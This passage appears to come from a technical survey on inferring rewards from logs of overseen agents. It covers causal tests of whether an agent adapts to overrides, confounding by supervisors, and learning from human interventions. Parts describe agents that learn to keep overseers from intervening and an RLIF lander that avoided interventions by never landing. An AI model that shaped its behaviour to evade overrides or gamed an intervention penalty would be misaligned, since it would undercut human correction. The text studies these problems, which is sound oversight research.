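A designer with access to the training process can test how an agent responds to oversight. *Discovering Agents* applies its causal test to the MAMDP. Its causal graph has a variable for each decision, a variable for the possibly overridden action, and a "mechanism" variable for the rule that determines each of them. The designer changes only the override mechanism and checks whether the agent's decision rule changes. *Discovering Agents* draws an arrow from the override mechanism to the decision rule, on the grounds that ignoring the overrides would generally be suboptimal. Q-learning on executed actions does ignore them, so the arrow should be missing for an agent trained that way.

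The results for Simulation-Oversight follow from the propositions. Without the supervisor, all the objectives have the same solution, which is to choose reality over simulation and to exploit in both. Adding the supervisor doesn't change what Q-learning and virtual Sarsa propose, but empirical Sarsa switches its first choice to simulation, and evolution strategies swit1ches to completing the task in simulation. Comparing behaviour with and without the supervisor therefore shows where an agent responds to overrides as well as whether it does. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives that reward maximisation creates. One is to reach states where overrides do less harm, which empirical Sarsa has, and the other is to shape the policy itself so that the overseer does not intervene.

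A second step can show whether the agent cares about overrides for their own sake. The designer makes the executed action irrelevant to everything that follows, including rewards, and changes the override rule again. An agent that treated overrides only as obstacles to reward should stop responding to such changes. If its proposals still shift, it values being overridden, or not being overridden, in itself.

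The change of supervisor must come before or during training and last long enough for the agent to learn from it. A trained policy with frozen parameters will not adapt to a new supervisor, so testing it after deployment would make every agent look like a Q-learner. *Discovering Agents* therefore treats the training process and the policy together as the agent.

The test can also give a false positive, in which a robot that merely lacks experience appears to have adapted to its supervisor. Suppose the designer compares two table-based Q-learners, one trained without a supervisor and one trained under a supervisor who replaces every ward trip. The first robot learns what the ward is worth, but the second never enters it, so its estimate stays at the initial value. The two may well make different proposals as a result. The designer can check for this by repeating the supervised run with a different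 initial value. If the robot proposes the ward when the initial value is high and avoids it when the value is low, its proposals are not evidence about its reward for the ward.

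## When the overseer is a confounder

In the examples so far, the supervisor has reacted to the robot's proposals or to its policy. Human supervisors also react to things missing from the log, such as an emergency on the ward's camera feed. Confounding has an exact meaning that fits only some of the logs in which an overseer changed the agent's actions, and those logs need different remedies from the rest.

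### Seeing an action and setting it

A confounder is an unrecorded cause of both the executed action and its outcome. It makes P(y | x, s) differ from P(y | do(x), s). The first is the probability of outcome y among the logged visits to state s on which action x took effect. The second is the probability of y if something forced x on every visit to s. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, define do(x) as an operation that replaces the rule normally setting the action with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

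An override resembles this operation because the supervisor sets the robot's action, but do(x) applies whatever the circumstances, while supervisors choose when to override. Langlois and Everitt point out that an intervention, unlike conditioning, affects only what lies downstream of it. If somebody forced the robot to take the detour on every visit, we could learn nothing about the patients from a detour, but in a real log it may be a sign that one of them was in trouble.

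A designer can use a causal graph to check for confounding without any numbers. Five nodes are enough: the recorded state S, the robot's proposal D, the executed action X, the outcome Y and the supervisor's private information U. An arrow means one node directly influences another. No arrow runs from X to D, because the robot decides before the supervisor does. *Discovering Agents* also omits this arrow in its graph of overridable decisions, where the agent sees the state but not the modification.

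A backdoor path is a route between X and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X. One example is X ← S → Y, where the state S influences both the action X and the outcome Y. The designer can block this path by comparing only visits to the same state. If the recorded variables block every backdoor path, the designer can correctly determine the effects of the actions from the log.

### An overseer who uses only the record

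Suppose the supervisor sees only what the log contains. The graph is S → D → X → Y, with arrows also from S to X and Y. Every backdoor path runs through S, so P(y | x, s) equals P(y | do(x), s) and there is no confounding.

The earlier robot's supervisor changes nine in ten ward proposals into detours. The hospital figures in this section are illustrative, like the earlier ones. Suppose the average penalty is 5 for crossing the ward and 2 for the detour. The 7% of visits that end in the ward still have an average penalty of 5, because the supervisor picked them without any extra information about them. The designer therefore estimates both penalties correctly. The only error is misclassifying the robot's choices, which inverting the supervisor's rule corrects.

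Private information does not change this unless it also affects the outcome. A supervisor who intervenes more often when tired makes the log more variable, but tiredness doesn't make the ward harder to cross. Confounding can also arise without an overseer. If the robot's sensors detect a spill that the log omits, the spill affects both the robot's proposal and the outcome.

### An overseer who knows more

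The graph now also has arrows from U to X and from U to Y. The robot always proposes crossing the ward. An emergency occurs there on half of all visits, and the supervisor always responds by ordering the detour. Nobody records the emergencies. The penalty for crossing is 0 without an emergency and 10 with one, and the penalty for the detour is always 2.

| | Crossing the ward | Taking the detour |
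|---|---|---|
| Average cost in the log | 0 | 2 |
| Average cost if the robot did this on every visit, with no overseer | 5 | 2 |

The log ranks the two routes in the wrong order because it only includes crossings on calm days; the supervisor stopped the others. A designer who trusted the log's averages would remove the supervisor and let the robot cross every time. The robot would then lose 5 per visit, compared with 1 under supervision.

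The designer can also misjudge the robot from the log, which records a crossing on half the visits and a detour on the other half. A designer who assumes a Boltzmann agent computes log-odds of zero and concludes that the robot is indifferent between the two, when in fact it proposes crossing the ward every time. A designer who combines both mistakes would think that on half its visits the robot chooses a detour that costs 2 more than crossing, and would conclude that its reward function either ignores costs or gives the detour a bonus of exactly 2.

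Recording the robot's proposals would correct the misreading of the robot but not the cost estimates, since the path X ← U → Y stays open whatever the robot proposed. Recording the emergencies would block that path, but the designer still couldn't learn from the log that crossing during an emergency costs 10, because it contains no such crossings. If the supervisor instead let one in ten of those crossings through, a log without the emergencies would show an average crossing cost of 0.91, which still looks better than the detour. A log with the emergencies would show a cost of 0 on calm days and 10 otherwise, and weighting the two equally would give the correct average of 5.

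Confounding also distorts the estimated dynamics, which most IRL methods need. In an overseen system, estimating transition probabilities from executed actions works as long as the overseer uses only recorded information. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, write out what such an estimate contains when a context z is missing:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, z, a) P(z | s, a), with the sum over contexts z.

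The weights P(z | s, a) depend on the action. In the hospital log, the weight on "emergency" is 0 for crossing and 1 for the detour, but a robot without a supervisor would face an emergency half the time on either route. Inferring a reward with these transitions would mean assuming that the ward is always calm when the robot crosses.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos correct the expected reward with proxy variables, recorded quantities that carry information about the missing context. In the hospital, the number of nurse calls in the preceding minutes might serve as a proxy. The proxies have to satisfy invertibility conditions, much as the designer needs an invertible K to recover proposals. The method keeps the averaged transition model as a surrogate and needs data with recorded rewards. A designer who has logged delivery costs could use it to correct them, but not to recover the reward the robot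 pursues, because the log doesn't contain that reward.

### Deleting the overridden steps

If a designer deletes every step flagged as an override, the robot will have proposed all the remaining actions. But these actions may not represent the robot's overall behaviour, because the supervisor chose which ones to override.

Suppose the robot proposes waiting with probability 0.2, a detour with 0.1 and a ward trip with 0.7, and the overseer overrides nine in ten ward proposals. The proposals that are not overridden are then 0.20 waiting, 0.10 detours and 0.07 ward trips, or shares of 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19. In these steps, the log-odds of the detour over the ward are log(0.10/0.07) = +0.36, while the robot's true value is −1.95. A designer who uses only the robot's genuine choices therefore still wrongly ranks the detour above the ward.

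This is selection bias. It needs no hidden cause of the outcome, and it would arise under a supervisor who flips coins. If the supervisor overrides action i with probability rᵢ, deletion shifts the log-odds of i over j by

log [(1 − rᵢ)/(1 − rⱼ)].

For the detour compared with the ward, this is log(1/0.1) = 2.30, which is the entire error. Deleting overridden steps does no harm if the supervisor overrides every action equally often. A designer who knows the override rates can correct the shares by counting each surviving step 1/(1 − rᵢ) times.

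Selection and private information together can produce a subtler mistake. Suppose the robot proposes the ward and the detour equally often at random, and knows nothing about emergencies, which again occur on half of visits. The supervisor overrides ward proposals during emergencies, and the designer deletes the overridden steps. Later the designer adds the times of the emergencies to the log. The remaining log contains as many ward trips as detours on calm visits, but only detours during emergencies. The robot appears to care about patients in distress, although its reward includes no such concern and it could not observe the emergencies.

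The graph explains why. Whether a step survives depends on both the proposal and the emergency, and restricting attention to a common *effect* of two variables creates an association between them. Statisticians call such a variable a collider. Adding the emergencies to the log closes the path through U, but the designer has already created a new association by choosing which steps to keep. (Leaving the overridden steps in as if the robot had chosen the detour would give the same false impression.)

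### Matching an expert who saw more

Causal research on imitation deals with a closely related situation, in which an expert acts on information missing from the record. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim use the example of drone footage of highway traffic. A driver decides whether to accelerate partly by watching the tail light of the car in front, which the drone cannot see from above. In their numerical example, the driver always earns a reward of 1. A policy that copies how often the driver accelerates, given the recorded speeds and positions, earns 0.5. It accelerates as often as the driver did, but not always at the right moments, because it lacks the tail light data.

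They then prove when copying works. Let Z be a set of recorded variables the imitator may use. Z is "π-backdoor admissible" if it blocks every backdoor path between the action and the reward. If such a set exists, a policy that copies P(x | z) earns the same distribution of rewards as the expert. If none exists, the graph alone cannot guarantee that any policy learned from the record will match the expert, though Zhang and colleagues show that the particular probabilities in the record sometimes make a match possible.

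In the hospital example, the expert is the robot and its supervisor acting together, because the theorem concerns the source of the executed actions. If the supervisor uses only the record, S is admissible, so a new robot that took each action as often as it was executed in each state would match the supervised robot's costs without supervision. If the supervisor sees emergencies, no admissible set exists. An unsupervised robot that crosses with probability p has an average cost of 2 + 3p. Copying the log means p = 0.5 and a cost of 3.5, and even the best choice, p = 0, gives a cost of 2, twice that of the supervised robot.

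*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) divides hidden confounders into a part that the expert can observe, which may affect the reward, and a part that the expert cannot, which affects only states and actions directly. An overseen system would need a finer division, because its "expert" is the robot and the supervisor together, and only the supervisor knew of the emergency when the robot chose its proposal. Including the emergency in the robot's reward function because "the expert" responded to it would attribute the supervisor's concerns to the robot.

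None of these results recovers a reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the reward is unrecorded, the record cannot determine how much reward a policy would receive. The theorem guarantees only that the imitator does as well as the expert, however well that is. Matching the expert and computing a policy's reward are separate problems, and either can be possible without the other. In one of their examples, an imitator matches the expert although nobody could compute its reward. In another, one could compute what each policy would receive if the rewards were recorded, but every policy receives half as much as the expert.

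The factor of two in these examples comes from rewards designed to punish a badly timed action as heavily as possible. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) also tests 10,000 random environments for each of several causal graphs. When the imitator used the inputs that the theory recommends, the average gap to the expert was 0.04% to 0.05%. Where the usual choices of inputs caused bias, it was 0.13% to 0.27%. Confounding therefore did much less damage in a typical random environment than in a hand-built one. But supervisors step in when an action would be harmful, rather than at random, and the hand-built examples share that pattern.

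Recording more variables does not always help an imitator. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) simulate a four-legged robot crossing a maze in a hidden wind. The recorded variables include a compass reading that depends both on the wind and on the robot's orientation, which only the expert can see. The reading influences nothing, but it correlates with the expert's turns in the demonstrations. Methods that used the compass learned to turn by it and almost never reached the goal once the wind changed. Two new methods ignore the compass and use only causally relevant variables from a short window of recent steps. They reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average across the tasks. Earlier causal methods reached 85% to 89% in the medium maze but 13% to 71% in the large one.

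One of the two new methods trains on a "reward" of 1 for every step in the expert's data and 0 for every step of its own. This reward depends only on where a step came from, not on what the expert valued. High scores on such tests therefore show that an imitator can cope with confounding, but they are little evidence about whether anyone could infer the expert's reward.

All of this assumes that the designer can draw the causal graph. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*, note that this knowledge may not be available, and turn to partial identification, which only narrows the possibilities. For example, a hospital designer may know that the supervisor watches a camera feed but not which things on it matter.

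### Inverse reinforcement learning with a hidden cause

IRL looks for the reason behind the behaviour, so without confounding it can sometimes do better than copying. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an expert picks actions at random and earns 0.5, while an IRL learner that knows the general form of the reward finds a policy that earns 1.

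Their method treats the problem as a game:

min over π of max over R of { E[R | expert] − E[R | do(π)] }.

The inner step finds the reward function, within a family of allowed ones, that maximizes the expert's lead over the learner. The outer step finds the policy that minimizes this worst-case lead. If the final value is zero or less, the learner does at least as well as the expert under every reward in the family, including the true one.

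The weak point is E[R | do(π)], the expected reward of a policy that nobody has tried. In Example 66 of Bareinboim and colleagues, a learner estimates it from confounded data. The front car decelerates (U = 1) or does not (U = 0) with equal probability. The driver sees this and accelerates (X = 1) exactly when U = 0. The outcome Y is 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1, so the driver's outcome is always 1. The reward is αY, where α is positive but unknown.

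The record contains X and Y but not U. Y = 1 in every entry, whether the driver accelerated or held back, so the learner concludes that every policy earns α, as the driver does. But if it picks "always accelerate", it earns 0.5α, because the front car decelerates half the time. In the ward example, crossing likewise appears to carry no penalty because the supervisor allowed it only when there was none.

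Ruan and colleagues repair the game by restricting it to policies whose inputs form a minimal admissible set, meaning that removing any variable would open a backdoor path. For these policies, the record determines the distribution of outcomes, so standard IRL algorithms can solve the game. The repaired method would work in the simplest overseen graph, where the supervisor uses only the record and S cannot be made smaller, but not when there are unrecorded emergencies, because then no admissible set exists.

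Even the repaired method guarantees only the policy it returns, and the reward function it produces along the way is a worst-case guess. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that, in an unconfounded version of the driving example, changing α does not change the probabilities of X and Y, so no amount of data can narrow α down. The restriction to positive α in Example 66 came from outside the data. It determines which policy is best, but not how much the driver cares about distance or whether the driver cares about something else that is correlated with distance.

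### Measuring what is missing

Research on missing observations comes closer to the designer's problem, because it aims to describe the decision-maker's reward. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) imagine doctors who give Treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset omits blood pressure, ordinary IRL assigns B the higher reward and treats the 25% of decisions that chose A as mistakes. The data fit equally well with the doctors always choosing correctly, based on information missing from the dataset.

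Their method assumes that the decision-makers are near-optimal and estimates how much information must be missing for that to be true. It first fits one reward function to all the recorded episodes. It then freezes this function and adds a separate adjustment for each episode, penalised to stay as small as the observed actions allow. The average size of the adjustments measures the missing information.

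In simulated navigation tasks, the size of the adjustments increased with the amount of hidden information. The average size was 1.2 for one hidden left-or-right instruction, 1.1 for a single instruction that governed two turns, and 2.7 for two independent instructions. The method also placed its adjustments near the forks where the instructions mattered. On intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure, the size was 13.7 when the learner received only the time, 13.6 when it also received variables with little predictive value, and 5.6 when it received all the recorded variables. With all the variables, the fitted policy agreed with clinicians on 89% of actions, compared with 63% for ordinary IRL.

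Applied to the ward log, the method would probably find, correctly, that something unrecorded separates the crossings from the detours. It would express this as a reward that favours the detour in some episodes, and it would assign that reward to a single near-optimal decision-maker. But the robot alone is not near-optimal, since it heads for the ward in every emergency. The method would make a different error if a supervisor overrode proposals at random. The detours would be just as hard to predict from the record, and the method would treat them as a sign of missing information even though no relevant fact was missing.

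Benac and colleagues state that they cannot recover the missing information. For a log of overseen actions, their measure is most useful as a warning, because it shows where the recorded information fails to explain the actions. It does not show whether this is due to what the agent knew, what the overseer knew or how often the overseer chose at random.

### Assigned and received treatment

Medical trials have a well-developed way of handling a gap between what someone selects and what takes effect. A trial assigns treatments at random, but some patients don't take the one they were assigned. Those who do may be healthier or more careful than those who don't, so a comparison by treatment *received* is confounded. Trials can avoid this by comparing patients by treatment *assigned*, which is unrelated to their health because it was chosen at random. This comparison measures the effect of the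 assignment, including the effect of non-compliance.

The proposal corresponds to the assigned treatment, the executed action to the treatment received, and the supervisor to the patient who decides whether to comply. Suppose the robot proposes the ward and the detour equally often at random. Visits on which it proposes the ward have an average cost of 1, because the supervisor changes half of them to detours, and visits on which it proposes the detour have a cost of 2. Proposing the ward therefore lowers the average cost by 1 under the present supervisor. This comparison is valid even though nobody recorded the emergencies.

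The analogy also lets us calculate the gain per actual crossing, relative to the detour. A ward proposal leads to a crossing half the time and a detour proposal never does, so the gain is 1/0.5 = 2. This figure is correct for calm visits, when the supervisor would "comply", but it doesn't apply to emergencies, when crossing would be worse than the detour by 8. A designer thinking of removing the supervisor needs the average over all visits, on which crossing is worse by 3, and that average still can't be calculated this way.

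The calculation works only if the proposals are random once the state is fixed. A Boltzmann agent's noise can make them random, but a robot that always proposes the ward provides no comparison. If a robot has unlogged sensors, the condition fails because its proposals reflect unrecorded causes of the outcome. Those proposals then carry information about the causes that random proposals would not. Bareinboim and colleagues study semi-autonomous systems that take a human operator's intended action as an input before deciding what to execute. The operator may have noticed something that the system's sensors missed, and the best policy that uses the intention does at least as well as the best one that ignores it. In a simulation, a system that could use the intention at most 10% of the time gained little, while one with a limit of 90% came close to the best possible result.

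The analogy with non-compliance in trials is limited because the designer is trying to find out why the agent proposed what it did, while a trial's lottery assigns treatments at random and has no motive to infer. Methods for non-compliance can correct the costs and transition probabilities used in IRL, but they take the proposals as given and don't explain the reward behind them. An agent trained under supervision may also adapt its proposals to the overseer, whereas a lottery doesn't change with how many patients comply. Finally, patients who refuse a treatment are deciding about their own health, so their refusals may reflect what they want for themselves, but when a supervisor turns the robot away from the ward, the refusal is evidence about the supervisor's reward.

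## What interventions reveal about the overseer's reward

The supervisor could have let the robot's proposal stand, so replacing it was a choice. We can try to explain that choice with inverse reinforcement learning by treating the supervisor as the agent. The inferred reward is then the supervisor's, which may differ from both the robot's and the designer's. It may also reflect information missing from the log, such as the camera feed from the ward.

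Replacing an agent's proposed action takes the overseer some effort, while letting it stand takes none. An override therefore suggests that the overseer thought the improvement was worth the effort, and letting the action stand suggests, at most, that they did not.

### Value gaps and effort

*MILE* (model-based intervention learning; Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) turns this reasoning into a formula. In the paper's example, a household robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. Someone watching is more likely to take over if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because the likely outcome is worse. The decision also depends on whether they expect the robot to hit the jar.

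Q_O(s, a) is the long-run value the overseer assigns to action a in state s, measured in units of the overseer's noise scale. The model has three steps.

1. The overseer has a replacement in mind, drawn from their own Boltzmann policy: π_O(a | s) is proportional to exp(Q_O(s, a)).
2. The overseer has a mental model of the robot, π̂(a′ | s), which gives the probability of each action they think it might take. They need this because they must decide before seeing the robot's action. If they can see the proposal, as the hospital supervisor can, π̂ puts all its weight on that proposal.
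3. With replacement a in mind, the overseer steps in with probability Φ(Q_O(s, a) − E[Q_O(s, a′)] − κ), where the expectation is over the mental model and κ is the effort of intervening.

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, not the shaping function from earlier. It equals 0.16 at −1, 0.5 at 0 and 0.84 at 1. Averaging step 3 over the replacements in step 1 gives the overall intervention rate in state s.

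Suppose the hospital supervisor always thinks of the detour when the robot proposes the ward. The hospital figures in this section are again illustrative. If the supervisor values the detour 2 units above the ward and the effort of intervening subtracts 1 unit, the override rate is Φ(2 − 1) = 84%. The rate is the same if the gap is 3 units and the effort subtracts 2. A designer who sees only the rate therefore can't tell whether the supervisor cares a lot but finds it hard to intervene, or cares less and finds it easy.

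The scale is uncertain too. If the normal distribution has standard deviation τ instead of 1, the rate depends only on (gap − κ)/τ. Korkmaz and Bıyık set both κ and τ by hand for each task, with κ between 3 and 150 and τ between 1 and 200. This is harmless when the aim is to train a working robot, but the chosen settings partly determine any preference strength inferred from such a model.

Comparing situations helps if the effort and the scale τ are the same in each. If τ = 1 and a supervisor overrides 84% of ward proposals when patients are resting and 50% when they are awake, the gap is one unit larger when they are resting. The designer learns the difference between the gaps but not the size of either.

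### What the corrections add

The overseer's choice of replacement action is also evidence about their reward. Under the Boltzmann assumption, the log-odds of two replacements equal the difference in their value to the overseer, however much effort intervening takes. If the overseer values the detour 1 unit above waiting, they should choose it about 2.7 times as often.

Knowing that difference would let the designer distinguish the two supervisors above. If both value the detour 1 unit above waiting, and the robot sometimes proposes to wait, the supervisor with an effort of 1 would override Φ(1 − 1) = 50% of those proposals, while the one with an effort of 2 would override Φ(1 − 2) = 16%. The designer could infer the effort from the override rate for waiting, then use it with the override rate for the ward to infer the gap they wanted.

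However, the log contains only the replacements that the supervisor thought worth making. Suppose the robot always proposes the ward. The supervisor values the detour at 2, waiting at 1 and the ward at 0, and the effort of replacing an action is 1.

| Replacement in mind | Share of intentions | Chance of stepping in | Share of recorded interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 67% | 84% | 80% |
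| Wait | 24% | 50% | 18% |
| Ward | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The recorded log-odds are 1.52 for the detour over waiting and 3.67 for the detour over the ward, but the true differences are 1 and 2. Both preferences look stronger in the log than they are because the supervisor is more likely to intervene when they have a good alternative in mind. The comparison with the ward also depends on rare takeovers in which the supervisor does what the robot was about to do anyway. A log that counts only changed actions would omit these takeovers, and the replacements could not be used to estimate the ward's value.

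The training procedure in *MILE* leaves out this selection. It calculates the probability of a recorded correction as π_O(a | s) times the overall intervention rate, which treats the choice of replacement and the decision to step in as independent, although steps 1 and 3 make them dependent. A designer who wants to infer the overseer's values should instead multiply π_O(a | s) by the probability that the overseer steps in when they have action a in mind.

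Selection can also distort comparisons between whole runs. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person who demonstrates a task after noticing a robot's mistake. It warns that if the person starts the task over, the demonstration may earn less reward on average than the robot's run did, because the learner looks only at runs in which the person noticed a mistake.

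Suppose the robot reaches the junction only when the lift is working, which is half the time. Reaching it earns 10, and the robot's mistake there loses 2, so every run with a spotted mistake earns 8. A supervisor who never makes the mistake but starts a new run earns 10 or 0 depending on the lift, which averages 5. A learner who assumed that the demonstration must be better than the run it corrects would infer the wrong reward. Amin, Jiang and Singh avoid this by having the supervisor start from the state where the robot erred, so that both face the same circumstances. Corrections made by taking over in the middle of a run already meet this condition.

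### Testing the model

Korkmaz and Bıyık train two neural networks together, one for the overseer's policy and one for the overseer's mental model of the robot. Half the training loss measures how well the networks predict when the overseer steps in, and the other half measures how well the policy predicts the replacement actions. The robot then uses the learned policy as its own. The method does not produce a reward function, but differences in the policy's log-probabilities estimate differences in Q_O.

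The method was tested in simulation on Lunar Lander and three robot-arm tasks: opening a drawer, inserting a peg and pressing a button. It was compared with methods including HG-DAgger, which imitates only the corrections, and IWR and Sirius, which also imitate the actions the overseer left alone but give them different weights. With few interventions, the new method was best or tied for best on every task. When training alternated with data collection on the drawer and peg tasks, it matched the intervening expert's success rate within ten rounds and then exceeded it.

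The simulated overseers followed the same intervention model that the learner assumed, so these results show that the method works when the model is right, but not whether people behave this way. Tests with people are more informative about that. On a real robot arm that had to fit an octagonal block through a tight hole, the method reached 80% success after four rounds of three supervised attempts, while the competing methods barely improved. In a separate study, ten people supervised the arm and intervened at about 30–40% of steps. The intervention model predicted their interventions better than either a standard neural network or always predicting no intervention.

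Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge two limits. Their model uses only the current state, although a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that the overseer accurately predicts what the robot will do. If the overseer wrongly believes the robot is about to run into a bed, the override shows how much the overseer dislikes collisions with beds, but reveals little about the action the robot would have taken.

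### Avoiding interventions without doing the task

Another approach makes no attempt to model the overseer's choice. It treats every intervention as a penalty and trains the agent to avoid them. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, work out what this objective leaves undecided. They describe a policy by its discounted visitation frequencies,

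d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at time t),

which sum to one over all states and actions. The frequencies that an agent can achieve form a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces. If e(s, a) is the probability that action a in state s triggers an intervention, the expected intervention rate is Σ d(s, a) e(s, a). Since this is a linear function of d, it reaches its lowest value on a face of the polytope, which may be a single corner, an edge or something larger. Avoiding interventions confines the agent to that face but does not select a point on it.

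At a single junction that the robot visits repeatedly, the visitation frequencies are the probabilities that it waits, takes the detour or enters the ward. The possible values form a triangle with one action at each corner. A supervisor who stops only ward trips confines the robot to the edge between waiting and the detour. A robot that always waits is on that edge, so it never triggers an intervention even though it delivers nothing.

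Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative the interventions are by how much the true reward r* can vary on the face:

max over d, d′ on the face of Σ [d(s, a) − d′(s, a)] r*(s, a).

A small value means the interventions are informative, because every policy that avoids them then does about equally well. Suppose the supervisor gives a reward of 2 to detours, 1 to waiting and 0 to ward trips. If the supervisor stops only ward trips, the best and worst points on the edge differ by 1. If the supervisor also stops the robot when it waits, only the detour corner remains and the difference is 0.

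This makes the supervisor's reward harder to infer. A supervisor who stops only ward trips intervenes in the same way whether they prefer the detour to waiting or the reverse. Pronovost and colleagues prove more generally that if the face contains more than one point, then for any point a learning method selects, some reward function makes another point better. A designer must assume a true reward to calculate the measure, so they can't use it to certify a log when the overseer's reward is unknown.

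In the clearest example, a supervisor stops a simulated lander when it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF, an earlier method by Luo and colleagues, treats interventions as negative rewards. It trained the lander to avoid them by staying away from the ground, so the lander never landed.

The theory explains this result. RLIF adds a small bonus for randomness to the intervention penalty. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, if intervention-free behaviour is possible, the method becomes equivalent to maximising entropy as the weight of the bonus approaches zero, with zero reward everywhere, in a version of the environment that permits only that behaviour. Nothing in that objective favours landing over hovering. RLIF still performs well when interventions are frequent and specific enough to rule out almost everything except the task.

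Residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT) starts from an existing policy π₀, such as one trained on demonstrations, and penalises both interventions and departures from π₀. In the same limit, it maximises entropy plus a reward of log π₀(a | s), instead of a reward of zero. This is the trivial reward from the first section, which fits any Boltzmann policy. Where the interventions give no information about the task, RIFT therefore relies on what π₀ already contains, and it infers nothing further about the overseer's reward.

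In a Lunar Lander experiment, a simulated supervisor intervened when an action's value fell too far below that of the best available action. RIFT landed successfully in 99% of attempts and RLIF in 62%. Pronovost and colleagues checked where RIFT's advantage came from by building a prior policy using only the intervention penalty. This policy succeeded almost half the time on its own, but RIFT barely improved it, as the theory predicts for a prior that adds no information about the task.

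### When people step in

These supervisors were programs, but *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks, which produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 steps. For comparison, it also trained a reference policy for each task and estimated how valuable each state and action was for completing the task.

People tended to step in after the estimated value of the robot's situation had levelled off or fallen over several steps. The quality of its individual actions looked almost the same just before an intervention as at other times, which suggests that people were not reacting to single bad actions.

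Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simple model from this pattern. It gives one probability of intervention if the value has risen by less than a threshold over the last k steps, and another if it has risen by more. On held-out data, 17.5% of the interventions it predicted occurred, and it predicted 61% of all interventions. The corresponding figures were 11% and 45% for a rule based on the quality of the current action, and 8% on both measures for random guessing at the human rate of intervention. The progress model is better, but most of the interventions it predicts still don't happen, so the timing of a single intervention is weak evidence about any particular action.

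This result counts against treating each override as a judgment of the current action, as RLIF does when it assigns the penalty. It is less direct evidence against *MILE*, because the rule that Teegavarapu and colleagues tested includes neither effort nor a mental model of the robot. According to the study, participants stepped in when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to do this, that instruction partly explains why progress mattered.

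The corrections were often poor by the reference policy's standard. The task would take 3.16 times as long after a correcting action as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for actions in ordinary human demonstrations. About 30% of intervention segments moved the robot further from success. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

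These numbers may arise because people share the reference policy's objective but control the arm clumsily, in which case the designer needs a noisier model of the overseer. If people want something else, the designer needs a different reward. The reference policy scores only how soon the task succeeds, so a slow, gentle grasp would count as a mistake even if the person preferred it. Teegavarapu and colleagues observe that tasks often have several solutions, such as gripping an object from the left or the right, and that people's corrections may follow a different one from the robot's.

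Their learning method adds a small bonus to the steps that people controlled, which encourages the robot to explore there, but separately estimates long-run value from the task reward alone. On a real robot, its success rates were 10 to 50% higher than those of rival methods. The method makes sensible use of imperfect corrections when the task reward is known, but it doesn't help a designer who is trying to find that reward.

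### Comparisons before and after an intervention

An intervention can also show which of two behaviours the overseer prefers, without implying that either is ideal. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) extracts two kinds of comparison from 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot arm moving objects. The first ranks the corrected movement above the robot's planned continuation. The second ranks each step leading up to the intervention below the previous one, assuming that people intervene after watching the robot's behaviour get worse.

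Wang and Fitzgerald trained a separate value function on each kind of comparison and measured how far the goal it implied was from the person's actual goal, with 0 as a perfect match. Comparisons with the corrected movement, made at matching points along the two paths, scored 0.07, while comparisons from before the intervention scored 0.16. The comparisons from before the intervention were better for predicting how soon the person would intervene, with an average error of 0.94 seconds, against 1.18 seconds for comparisons with the corrected movement. A version of *MILE* adapted to learn values did significantly worse on both tasks than a method that combined the two kinds of comparison.

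The value functions did not come from the corrections alone, because training also favoured functions that pointed to the known goal. The results therefore show that corrections can help to predict a person's goal once researchers have labelled many examples, but not that a designer could recover an unknown reward from them. Still, the assumption of falling value fits the stalled progress that Teegavarapu and colleagues observed. Under that assumption, the steps just before an intervention are evidence of growing dissatisfaction, even though the overseer had not yet intervened.

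The system in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows the overseer the path the agent will follow over the next ten steps if it keeps repeating its current action, and the overseer intervenes if that path looks bad. This gives the designer a good idea of what the overseer expected, which *MILE* has to infer.

When the overseer replaces the agent's action aₙ with aₕ, the system records a preference for aₕ over aₙ in the current state and in each of the next L predicted states. The training loss for each recorded preference is

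−log sigmoid(β[log π(aₕ | s) − log π(aₙ | s)]),

where the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability and β sets how strongly each preference counts. For a Boltzmann agent, the bracket is the difference in value between the two actions. Each preference therefore amounts to a claim that the overseer values aₕ above aₙ in that state.

The claims about future states are guesses, because the overseer never chose an action there. If the supervisor steers the robot left at the junction to avoid a trolley, steering left is probably still right one step later, but four steps later it may mean hitting a wall. Cai and colleagues prove that, under certain bounds on values and probabilities, the learned policy's shortfall from the human's is of order

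√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist,

where ε is the error left after training, δ_pref measures how wrong the recorded preferences are, and δ_dist measures how far the states they cover differ from those the agent visits. A larger L covers more of the dangerous states but makes the preferences less accurate. In their driving simulator, L = 4 worked best.

With a real person supervising, the method reached a 76% success rate in that simulator after 10,000 steps, of which the person controlled 2,900. The best competing method reached 46%, with the person controlling 4,900 steps. In tests with a simulated expert, training on the preferences alone gave a 4% success rate, imitating the expert's actions gave 42%, and combining the two gave 81%. A comparison ranks only the two actions in it, so a policy can satisfy every comparison and still favour a third action that the overseer would have rejected.

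### When silence means approval

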